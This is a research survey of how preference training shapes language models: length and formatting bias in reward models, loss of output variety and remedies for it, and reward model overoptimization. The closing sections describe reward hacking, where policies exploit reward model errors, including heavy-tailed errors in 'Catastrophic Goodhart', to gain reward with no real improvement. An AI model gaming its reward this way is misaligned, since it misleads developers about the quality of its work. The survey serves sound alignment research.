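Length is the easiest part of style to measure. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) isolates the preference stage's effect on length by comparing the answers of SFT models built on Llama-7B before and after PPO. Its win rates come from the judgments of OpenAI models imitating human annotators.

| Preference data | Source of the preferences | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | PPO's win rate against SFT | Win rate with a length-only reward |
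|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, general questions | People | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack, technical questions | Upvotes on a website | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD, conversations | Automatic generation | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

To find how much of the reward gain was not due to length, the team grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards within each range. On WebGPT, PPO raised the average reward by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. PPO more than doubled the length of answers, so few of its answers fell in the same range as SFT answers. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and the share of the gain not due to length rose to 15%.

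For the last column, the team replaced the reward model with the formula $1 - |\text{length}/L - 1|$, where $L$ is a target length. On WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so an answer of 78 tokens scored 0.5 and one of 156 scored 1. Models trained with this formula won about as often as models trained with a reward model fitted to thousands of comparisons.

PPO on the length formula must have changed the answers in some way, besides making them longer, that the judges liked. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the WebGPT SFT model and kept the longest, the results averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The PPO policy's answers averaged just 118 tokens but won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains the difference, because repetitive padding is unlikely under the SFT model and the penalty therefore pushes the policy towards more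 descriptive ways of filling the space. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53%.

In the WebGPT data, people preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. Even a reward model that learned this slight preference exactly could have a large effect. If two kinds of answer differed only in length, a 55.7% preference would correspond to a reward gap of 0.23 points. At the team's β of 0.04, the best policy would multiply the odds of the longer kind by about 300.

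The actual reward model favored longer responses more strongly. Its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length (1 would be perfect), although it predicted only 61.5% of the human choices. The team found that reward models learned little from most comparisons and were most confident on those where length favored one response, including many they got wrong.

### Bold type and a confident tone

Reward models readily learn to prefer certain formatting. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) planted false comparisons in a set of 71,600. In 0.7% of the training pairs, a response in bold type was marked as better than an identical response without bold, and in 1.4%, a response laid out as a list was marked as better than the same response without the list. The reward model then preferred bold responses 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time.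 Real data contain similar imbalances. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several biases in widely used reward models to features that were more common in the responses people chose than in those they rejected.

Newer reward models don't always favour long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared how reward models scored short and wordy correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. An older model scored the wordy solutions higher, but some state-of-the-art ones had overcorrected and penalised them.

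Correcting a reward model's bias toward length can also make it less accurate. According to evidence cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), two methods of correcting for length lowered reward models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues had mixed results when they balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the SFT model and beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance.

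Some tests now focus on cases where people preferred the less elaborate answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) built one from votes on Arena, a website where users compare responses from anonymous models. It kept pairs where the losing response was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much formatting. A reward model biased towards length will do badly on this test. But a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would get a perfect score, so the test can't detect overcorrection.

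A confident tone is harder to isolate. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures other biases by counting features such as line breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks used for bold type. Confidence has no such marker, although JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark used in *BiasReducer*, includes comparisons for assertiveness. Confidence is also partly a matter of content. "This will work" and "this usually works" make different claims, and a judge who prefers the first because it sounds authoritative may be rewarding a false claim.

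### Style that helps, and style that only wins

In *How RLHF works, part 2* (Interconnects, 2024), Lambert objects to dismissing RLHF as "just style transfer", arguing that style is valuable in itself and closely tied to the information being conveyed. The RLHF Book gives an early model's and a modern model's answers to a question about sleeping better. The early answer is one sentence, while the modern one has headings and lists. The modern answer is easier to scan, but it also contains more advice, such as getting morning light and leaving bed when sleep won't come, so cutting it to one sentence would remove some of its content.

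Style helps when it lets the reader do something better. Numbered steps would probably help someone remove a stuck ring by winding thread around the swollen finger, because the order matters and both hands are busy. A cheerful opening and a closing summary might make raters prefer an answer without making the ring any easier to remove. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to give different versions to different readers and see who gets the ring off, rather than only ask which version people prefer. Lambert's example of helpful length is Starling Beta, a model that wrote longer answers and rose ten places on Arena. That ranking relies on users' votes, so it doesn't show whether the longer answers helped readers do anything better.

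Raghavendra and colleagues found that a model's style can win comparisons even when its answers are less accurate. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. The mathematics copy solved 46.5% of the GSM8K test problems, and the LIMA copy solved 14.7%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the chattier LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24% of the time. On questions that required combining facts, GPT-4o usually favoured the specialist. Its prompt was designed for general chat, and people who checked the arithmetic would presumably have chosen differently.

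Preference training can also improve human ratings while lowering benchmark scores. Interconnects quotes the developers of the Qwen models, who reported this result for DPO. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which controlling for length substantially changed how models ranked in crowdsourced human votes.

### What would show a change of substance

A gain in accuracy at equal length would be much better evidence that preference training changes more than style than a higher win rate would be. To test for such a gain, an SFT model and the same model after preference training would answer the same questions within the same word limit, and graders would mark only whether each answer was correct. Singhal and colleagues come close to this design by grouping answers by length, but they compare rewards from a model already biased towards length. Answers in the same group may also respond to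 different questions, and harder questions may need longer answers.

When advice can't be checked against an answer key, a third model could rewrite both responses in the same plain style before experts compare them. Someone would have to check that the rewriting hadn't corrected mistakes or dropped useful details.

A strict word limit would put models that reason in writing at a disadvantage. If training teaches a model to test its answer before giving it, the extra words help it reach that answer. Researchers could limit the length of the final answer and give every model the same, larger word limit for its reasoning. They could then vary the reasoning limit to see whether the trained model makes better use of the same number of words or only writes more.

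In its Llama 3 announcement, quoted by Interconnects, Meta said that PPO and DPO greatly improved the model's reasoning and coding, which would be a gain in substance rather than style. Meta explained that the model would sometimes produce the right reasoning for a question it struggled with, but couldn't select it until it had trained on preference rankings. If so, preference training gave users more correct answers, but the model could already produce those answers.

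## Does preference training make outputs less varied, and why?

A model that learns to select its best answers more consistently, as Meta said Llama 3 did, will also give fewer kinds of answer. This helps if the missing answers were mistakes, but hurts if the user wanted several ideas or if the usual approach fails and the model never tries another. Researchers call a loss of variety among responses to the same prompt *diversity collapse* or *mode collapse*.

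### Which stage removes the variety?

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMa model to summarise Reddit posts. They began with SFT, then ran PPO (β = 0.05) against a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. For each of 500 test inputs, they sampled 16 outputs from each model. They measured variety by counting distinct word sequences, comparing *embeddings* (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and checking how often sentences from different outputs contradicted one another.

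RLHF substantially reduced the variety among summaries of the same post. On some measures, it also made summaries of different posts more alike. But it improved the summaries, according to GPT-4's judgments, including those of news articles, which the model had not trained on. Since RLHF started from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, comparing the two models isolates the effect of preference training. The effect depends on the task, however. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that the same team found no meaningful difference in diversity when it tested models trained from human preferences to follow general instructions.

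Karouzos, Tan and Aletras followed more stages of training in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, which ranged from summaries and programs to stories and contested questions. Besides the base model, these came from three lines of training:

- Think has three versions, one each after SFT on written reasoning from two other models, after DPO and after RLVR.
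- Instruct also has three. Its SFT stage started from Think's SFT model and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without the written reasoning. DPO and RLVR followed.
- RL-Zero has six, all of which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Each model gave 16 responses to every prompt. The team removed any written reasoning and measured diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of the final answers. The table shows each change as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

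| Line | SFT | DPO | Final reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93 |

The final stage of Think and Instruct used verifiable rewards, so only the DPO column shows the effect of preference training. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 37% of the variety that remained after SFT (23 of 62 points). In the Think line, it removed about 11% (4 of 38), perhaps because SFT had left little to remove. On a few mathematics and programming tasks, DPO increased variety slightly.

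Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data largely determine when the collapse happens. The large drop in Think fits this, because two teachers will supply a narrow range of answers to imitate. Further SFT on the broader Instruct data restored a median of 40% of the variety Think had lost, so a collapsed model can recover some of it. The DPO figures are harder to interpret because the two lines entered DPO in different states and used different preference data (the Instruct set added multi-turn conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged). Either difference could have contributed to the larger drop.

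### Better stories that resemble one another

The conflict between quality and variety was sharpest in creative writing. GPT-4.1 mini judged stories from the finished Think and Instruct models better than the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. But the stories from each finished model were much more alike. Karouzos and colleagues calculated the effective number of different stories in each set of 16, which would be 1 if all the stories were the same and 16 if they had nothing in common. It fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for both finished models.

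Think's wording became more varied, with its score on a measure of distinct word sequences rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but the distance between its stories' embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Individual stories improved, but a reader who asks for 16 gets similar material in different words. The similarity may be more in theme or manner than in plot, since an automatic check for contradictions still rated the stories as logically distinct.

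The RL-Zero models' stories were nearly as varied as the base model's, but they won only about half of their comparisons with the base model's stories. The training didn't reward good stories, so this result doesn't show that a model can become a much better writer without losing variety.

### Lost errors and lost alternatives

A model can look varied because it makes many different mistakes, and losing that kind of variety does no harm. To separate mistakes from useful alternatives, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks whose answers a program can check. They measured diversity among all 16 responses, then among only the correct ones when there were at least two. Suppose the first measure falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and the second from 0.20 to 0.10. The drop among correct responses would be half the overall drop, so correct answers would have become more alike too.

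| Task | Share of the loss that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57% to 64% |
| Basic programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | under 10% |

These shares cover post-training as a whole, so they don't isolate DPO's effect. They also describe only final answers, without the reasoning. Two mathematical solutions that reach the same answer in different ways may therefore look nearly identical, so the experiment can't show how many strategies a model lost.

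Variety among attempts has practical value because repeated attempts help less when they repeat the same mistake. On a set of algebra problems, one of the RL-Zero models and a version of Think without its written reasoning both solved about 49% on a single attempt, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think version's by 7.

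### Two equally good answers

One cause of collapse is the training objective itself. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the policy that perfectly successful training would produce. This policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$.

Suppose an SFT model answers the question about a stuck ring with soap 60% of the time, cold water 4% of the time and bad advice the rest of the time. Judges like soap and cold water equally, so both have a reward of 1, and bad advice has a reward of 0. At β = 0.1, the best policy is:

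| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soap | 60% | 1 | 93.75% |
| Cold water | 4% | 1 | 6.25% |
| Bad advice | 36% | 0 | 0.003% |

Soap was 15 times as common as cold water before training, and it still is. Lowering β removes the remaining bad advice but cannot change that ratio. More exploration wouldn't help either, because ordinary sampling already produces cold water about once in 25 responses. The objective gives no extra reward for using both good answers equally.

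In this case, training has removed only bad advice. Good answers start to disappear when their scores differ, and a reward model's scores almost always do. When β is small, even a slight difference nearly eliminates the lower-scoring answer. If soap scored 1.1 instead of 1, it would be 41 times as common as cold water at β = 0.1 and about 330,000 times as common at β = 0.01. If cold water scored 1.1 and soap scored 1, cold water would be about 1,500 times as common as soap at β = 0.01.

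The two answers would be equally common only if β equaled the difference in their rewards divided by the logarithm of the ratio between their starting probabilities, which here is $0.1/\ln 15$, or about 0.037. When there are many good answers, usually no single β makes them all equally common. Some developers hoped to preserve variety by reversing the KL divergence in the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the best policy but still leaves the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers unchanged.

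They also trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, and a program gave one point for either. They tried several values of β and different random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which had been more likely at the start of training.

This is worse than the formula predicts, unless the model hardly ever produced the other number originally. Random variation in sampling probably explains the rest. If a batch contains more 1s, the update can make 1 more likely, so the next batch tends to contain even more. Because both numbers earn the same reward, the reward doesn't push the model back towards 2, and a weak KL penalty does little to restore the original balance.

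### From a majority to near-unanimity

People's preferences differ, and the objective exaggerates whichever preference is more common. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider two responses that the reference model gives equally often. If a share $p$ of judges prefers the first, the Bradley-Terry formula makes the best policy's ratio between them

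$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If 80% of judges prefer A to B, the odds in A's favour are 4 to 1. At β = 0.1, training raises these odds to the tenth power, so the policy gives A about a million times as often as B. If only 55% prefer A, the policy gives A in 88% of its responses at β = 0.1, and at β = 0.01 it gives B about once in 500 million responses.

Slocum and colleagues give an example in which this harms problem-solving. Suppose judges prefer geometry solutions that reason from the figure to ones that use coordinates by 60% to 40%. At β = 0.1, a policy that initially used both methods equally would end up using coordinates only 1.7% of the time. If a hard problem requires coordinates, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would use them is just 24%. If the policy used coordinates 40% of the time, at least one of the 16 attempts would almost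 certainly use them.

Amplifying the majority is sometimes right. People who compared responses for HH-RLHF, the dataset Slocum and colleagues used in their experiments, disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this may have been random error. If the 20% who chose B simply misread it, a policy that nearly always gives A corrects their mistake. The comparisons alone don't show whether a minority has different tastes or made errors, and the objective treats both cases the same way.

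Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty is to blame. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead blames the goal of maximising average reward and argues that the penalty works against collapse. Splitting the penalty into two parts largely resolves the dispute:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

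The *entropy*, $H(\pi)$, is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. The *cross-entropy*, $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, is higher when the policy gives responses that the reference model would rarely give. The penalty is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, so subtracting it from the reward encourages both variety and closeness to the reference model. Korbak and colleagues showed that without the penalty, the best policy gives only top-scoring responses, so the pressure to concentrate can't come from the penalty. The more defensible part of Slocum and colleagues' argument is that β, the penalty's weight, controls both effects at once. A developer who raises β to get more variety also moves the policy back toward the reference model's behavior, including its bad advice.

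The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety despite having no KL penalty. This is consistent with the theory, which describes the end of perfect training, because these models were probably far from that point. They solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on a single attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

### A taste for the familiar

The preference data may also favour common answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators systematically prefer familiar text, a tendency they call *typicality bias*. They draw on findings in cognitive psychology and test the idea on preference datasets. According to Skobelev and colleagues, the tests showed that annotators tended to favour the response to which base models assigned a higher probability, even when the two responses were matched on correctness.

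The probability a base model assigns to a text is a reasonable measure of the text's familiarity because the model learned from human writing. But this probability also tends to be higher for clear, grammatical prose. Responses matched on correctness can still differ in writing quality, so the apparent preference for familiar text may partly be a preference for good writing.

Even a mild bias of this kind would matter. Suppose judges add $a \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to the reward they would otherwise give a response. The best policy then becomes

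$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1 + a/\beta}\; e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In the earlier example, soap and cold water are equally good answers, but soap starts out 15 times as common. If $a$ is 0.1, soap gains 0.27 points, enough for judges to choose it 57% of the time. At β = 0.1, the exponent is 2, so the ratio of soap to cold water rises from 15:1 to 225:1, and cold water falls from 6.25% of the answers to 0.4%.

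In the case GX-Chen and colleagues studied, where a common good answer and a rare one earned equal rewards, training didn't change how likely the two were relative to each other. Annotators' typicality bias makes the rare answer even less likely. Better reward models wouldn't solve this problem, because a model that predicted the annotators' preferences perfectly would reproduce their bias.

### How much variety is worth keeping?

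Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that researchers should count only variety among responses that are good enough to use. They compared Llama models at different stages of post-training, including versions trained with DPO, PPO and GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. In one test, they removed the goal from 108 competitive programming problems, leaving only a description of the input, and the models could write any program that accepted that input. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if all their outputs matched.

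Preference-trained models produced more variety than SFT or base models by this standard, although they often looked less varied on ordinary measures. Their valid programs were less diverse, but they wrote so many more of them that their total variety was still higher. For example, suppose a base model writes 100 programs, of which 20 run and do 20 different things. If a preference-trained model writes 80 that run and do 40 different things, a user gets twice as many usable ideas, even though half of the working programs are repeats.

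The result is a good reason not to treat every fall in diversity as harmful. But it doesn't settle whether models lose strategies, because the test compares only what programs compute. Two programs that sort a list by completely different methods would count as the same. The team's pairwise score also, oddly, treats a working program and a broken one as different, so a model that wrote the same working program half the time and broken code otherwise would score about 50%.

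The team also tested 100 creative writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini judging both the quality of the stories and their similarity. Preference-trained models again produced more variety when the measure accounted for quality. Karouzos and colleagues found that stories became much more alike after post-training, but their measure of variety did not account for quality. Both results can be right, because many of a base model's varied stories may be poor.

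A base model is also a questionable standard for how varied a model should be. Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people instead. They estimated how often two independent responses from a model would match, or how similar they would be, and divided this by the same figure for responses from two different people. A result of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people, and a result below 1 means the model is more varied than people.

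On public opinion surveys, three of four instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models were too uniform. Their median ratios were between 1.6 and 2.9, where a ratio above 1 means that a model's responses were less varied than people's. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model's solutions were more varied than those people had written. SFT on human responses moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions.

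This experiment shows that a finished model's outputs aren't always too uniform, and that imitation can restore variety if the examples are varied enough. Because it studied SFT, it doesn't show what preference training did to these models. The recovery here is consistent with the SFT collapse in Olmo 3 Think, because in both cases the model moved towards the variety of the examples it imitated.

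### Changing what training aims for

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA), raises the reward of good responses that the reference model rarely gives. The developer sets a threshold for a good response. In each batch, MARA finds the good response $z$ that is most likely under the reference model, then gives every good response $y$ the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

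In the example with equal rewards, cold water gains $0.1 \times \ln 15$, or 0.27 points. This exactly offsets soap's higher starting probability, so the best policy gives each answer half the time. In the experiment with 1s and 2s, many MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the required format.

The team also trained Qwen3-1.7B on requests from real users, with a reward model instead of human judges. They compared MARA with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO, on a separate set of creative prompts.

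| Training | Score from the reward model used in training | Score from a different reward model | Variety measured by embeddings | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA scored only about 0.1 to 0.2 points lower on the reward it was trained to raise, and a different reward model scored its responses higher than RLOO's. The gain in variety was modest. Each figure in the last column has a standard error of about 0.25, so the improvement with the usual penalty could be due to chance. Neither version increased variety as measured by embeddings.

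MARA's main weakness is that it equalises the probabilities of individual texts, whereas users care about kinds of answer. If the soap method has 1,000 good wordings and the cold-water method has 10, giving all 1,010 texts the same probability means recommending soap 99% of the time. One of the team's drug-discovery experiments may show the same problem. MARA helped a chemical language model find more high-scoring molecules (6,834 compared with 6,569), but they covered fewer broad structural groups (59 compared with 67). The drop in groups was within the variation between runs, and a similar experiment showed no such drop.

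Slocum and colleagues' remedy, *soft preference learning*, gives the two parts of the KL penalty separate weights. A new number, α, sets the reward for entropy, and β sets only the charge for responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\; e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

When α equals β, this is the ordinary solution. When α is twice β, every ratio between two responses' probabilities becomes the square root of what it is in the ordinary solution, so a million to one becomes a thousand to one, and 225 to 1 becomes 15 to 1. With α at 1, if 80% of judges preferred A to B, A would get four times the weight of B, before accounting for any difference in their starting probabilities.

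A larger α makes text less fluent because it weakens the influence of the reference model, which keeps garbled text rare. Garbled text that was a trillion times less likely than a good answer becomes only a million times less likely when α is twice β, and there are vastly more garbled texts than good ones. Consistent with this, Slocum and colleagues found that quality dropped at high values of α and that the method worked best between ordinary training and full proportionality.

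At moderate settings, soft preference learning did better than raising the *temperature*, the usual way to make each token's draw more random. The team trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The DPO version kept naming the doctor Amelia. Raising its temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but also produced many strings that were not words. Soft preference learning increased variety by a similar amount with much less damage to the text. The team also reports higher accuracy on difficult mathematics problems when the model could try repeatedly, which is where a second strategy would be most useful.

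Some developers try to keep the finished model varied by rewarding diversity directly, as in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), or by selecting more diverse preference data. Exploration bonuses also favour unusual responses, but they do so to find better ones during training. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains one model to answer under several role labels, with a diversity reward that also depends on quality. Without a label, the model gives a single answer as normal. Getting varied answers means generating one for each role, so the extra computation is needed only when a user wants alternatives.

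*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) proposes *stance-distribution matching*, which lets the developer decide how often each perspective should appear. Another language model identifies the perspective in each response, and training raises the reward while keeping the mix of perspectives close to the one the developer chose. This avoids MARA's problem with wordings, because 1,000 rewordings of the same view still count as one view. But the developer has to choose the perspectives and their shares in advance, so the method can preserve known perspectives but doesn't help find new ones.

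### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* offers a way to get more varied outputs without further training. The user asks the model to write several responses and give a probability for each. A model that keeps telling the same joke may write five different ones when asked for a set. Asking for five responses produces about five times as much text each time, and someone still has to choose among them. The probabilities are also only text that the model writes, so they may not match how often it would give each answer.

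This remedy seems to conflict with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes at the time of use cannot fix diversity collapse on their own. Their main evidence is that stopping Think from writing out its reasoning didn't restore variety and made the model less accurate on hard tasks. This rules out the reasoning format as the cause of the collapse, but it gives little evidence about prompts that explicitly request alternatives. A model that gives a narrow range of answers by default can still be able to produce others when asked.

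Training can also make models worse at expressing a different view when prompted. Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one side of questions about cultural values, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side by default. With more training, or a weaker KL penalty, they also became worse at taking the other side when the prompt told them to. Usually they could no longer recognise which answer expressed the requested view. The effect appeared with SFT, DPO and RLHF, and it extended to topics not covered in training.

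The training signal in these experiments was deliberately one-sided, so ordinary preference training, which mixes many goals, may do less damage. The team also restored much of the lost ability by training models only to recognise which answer matched which view. This training left their default behaviour mostly unchanged. Prompting for variety should therefore work best on models that still recognise the alternatives, even if they rarely choose them.

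### Variety and originality

More varied outputs are not necessarily more original. A model could suggest 16 different ways to remove a stuck ring that all appear in first-aid guides. The automatic measures used to test MARA compare a model's responses with one another, so they don't show whether any response would be new to a reader. MARA's quality scores came from reward models, which may, like annotators, favor familiar text.

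*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which Karouzos and colleagues cite, found very similar outputs across a wide range of aligned model families and sizes. Researchers who measure only one model can miss this similarity. If several models all suggest the same five plots, each may look varied on its own, but a person who consults all of them still sees only five. Making one model more varied would help that person only if it added plots the others didn't already suggest.

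Work on people who write with AI also suggests that originality and variety don't always increase together. According to Skobelev and colleagues, Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that AI assistance could improve the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more similar to one another. Readers who rate one story at a time would notice the improvement but not the similarity. To find out whether MARA or verbalized sampling makes a model more original, researchers would need to show people many responses from each version and ask which ideas were new to them and which were good.

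## What happens when the reward model is wrong?

Some training methods make unusual responses more common, either to find better ones or to keep a model's answers varied. These methods rely on a reward model to separate the good responses from the bad. Reward models make three kinds of errors, and more data fixes only some of them.

*Noise* is inconsistency in the judgments. A tired contractor picks the worse response by accident, or judges the same pair differently on different days. These errors favour no particular kind of response, so they tend to cancel out over many comparisons.

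*Bias* is a preference that judges share but doesn't reflect what the developer wants, such as a taste for longer answers or familiar text. More comparisons from the same judges only teach the reward model to copy the bias more exactly.

*Extrapolation error* arises when the reward model scores a response unlike any in its training data. The judges might have assessed the response correctly if they had seen it.

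Any noise left in the scores makes training look more successful than it is. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) consider a simple case where the score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, a response that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better on average. Training against such a score still never makes responses worse on average.

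### Why exploration exposes extrapolation errors

Suppose one response in a million advises pulling off a stuck ring with pliers, and the reward model scores this advice 2 points above everything else. Even if all 60,000 comparisons in a dataset were about stuck rings, the dataset would have only an 11% chance of containing such a response. The error could therefore stay in the reward model without affecting its accuracy on held-out comparisons.

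At β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of this response by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and recommends pliers 99.8% of the time. Training makes the highest-scoring responses more likely, and a very rare response's high score may come from a reward model error as easily as from a good idea.

New judgments can correct this. If developers ask people to compare the new policy's responses with the old one's, nearly every pair will compare pliers with soap. A few dozen choices would reveal an error that 60,000 earlier comparisons had probably missed. Language models also have a milder form of the problem seen in the Pong agents, whose judges compared only early play. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, several teams have responded by collecting new labels as the policy improves and retraining the reward model.

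Deliberate exploration can therefore help or harm. An exploration bonus leads the policy to overrated responses sooner, which is harmful if the reward model is fixed. If training collects new judgments in each round, the bonus helps, because judges compare those responses with others and their scores come down. New judgments also help to average out noise, but they repeat any bias the judges have.

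### A true score that rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can move before training against a reward model does more harm than good. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of human judges and treated its score, which they called the "gold" reward, as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one.

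This design removed two of the three errors. The labels had no noise because the large model always picked the response it scored higher, and no bias because its score defined quality. Any gap between the two scores came from what the small models failed to learn.

As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. The team described the true score as a function of $d$, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. For best-of-n selection and for reinforcement learning (RL), they fitted

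$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a_1 - b_1 d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a_2 - b_2 \log d)$$

The $a$ coefficients describe the early gain, and the $b$ coefficients describe how strongly errors eventually reduce that gain. Larger reward models had smaller $b$ values. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to extrapolation error, since the simple noise described above could not cause a decline.

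The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a_1/(2b_1)$. If, for illustration, $a_1 = 1$ and $b_1 = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, a divergence of $d^2 = 6.25$. Best-of-n selection has a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so it reaches the peak at about 1,400 samples, where the true score has risen by 1.25. Selecting from 16 samples would raise the score by 0.99, while selecting from 60,000 would reduce the gain to 1.16. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a_2/b_2 - 1}$.

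The team chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples. The formula then predicted the results well when the team ran the experiment with up to 60,000.

One riddle in the paper's appendix, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how selection can go wrong. The reward model that picked the answers had 12 million parameters.

| Samples | Selected answer | Small model's score | Large model's score |
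|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The selection was right with 10 samples, but with 100 it had changed from the sponge to a tornado. In the last row, the large model also scored the pothole above the sponge. Most people would not, so the "gold" reward has errors of its own. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their experiment. They measured the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want.

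Methods that don't train a separate reward model, such as DPO, also have this problem. A DPO policy implies a reward for every response, and that reward can also be wrong about responses outside the data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve used for reinforcement learning to DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the true score.

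### When a KL penalty gives no protection

Developers usually rely on the KL penalty to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether the penalty can fail altogether. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

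The effect of a wrong reward model depends on how often it makes enormous errors. The reward can be written as true quality plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. For example, if this probability is $1/x^3$, errors above one million occur once in $10^{18}$ responses. If a policy gives a response with an error that large once in 10,000 times and otherwise answers exactly as before, its average reward rises by at least 100 points. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.003, so at β = 0.1 the KL penalty is about 0.0003 points.

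Almost every user of that policy would see the same answers as before training, but the developer would see a very large increase in reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, there are always policies that achieve arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily small divergence and no real improvement.

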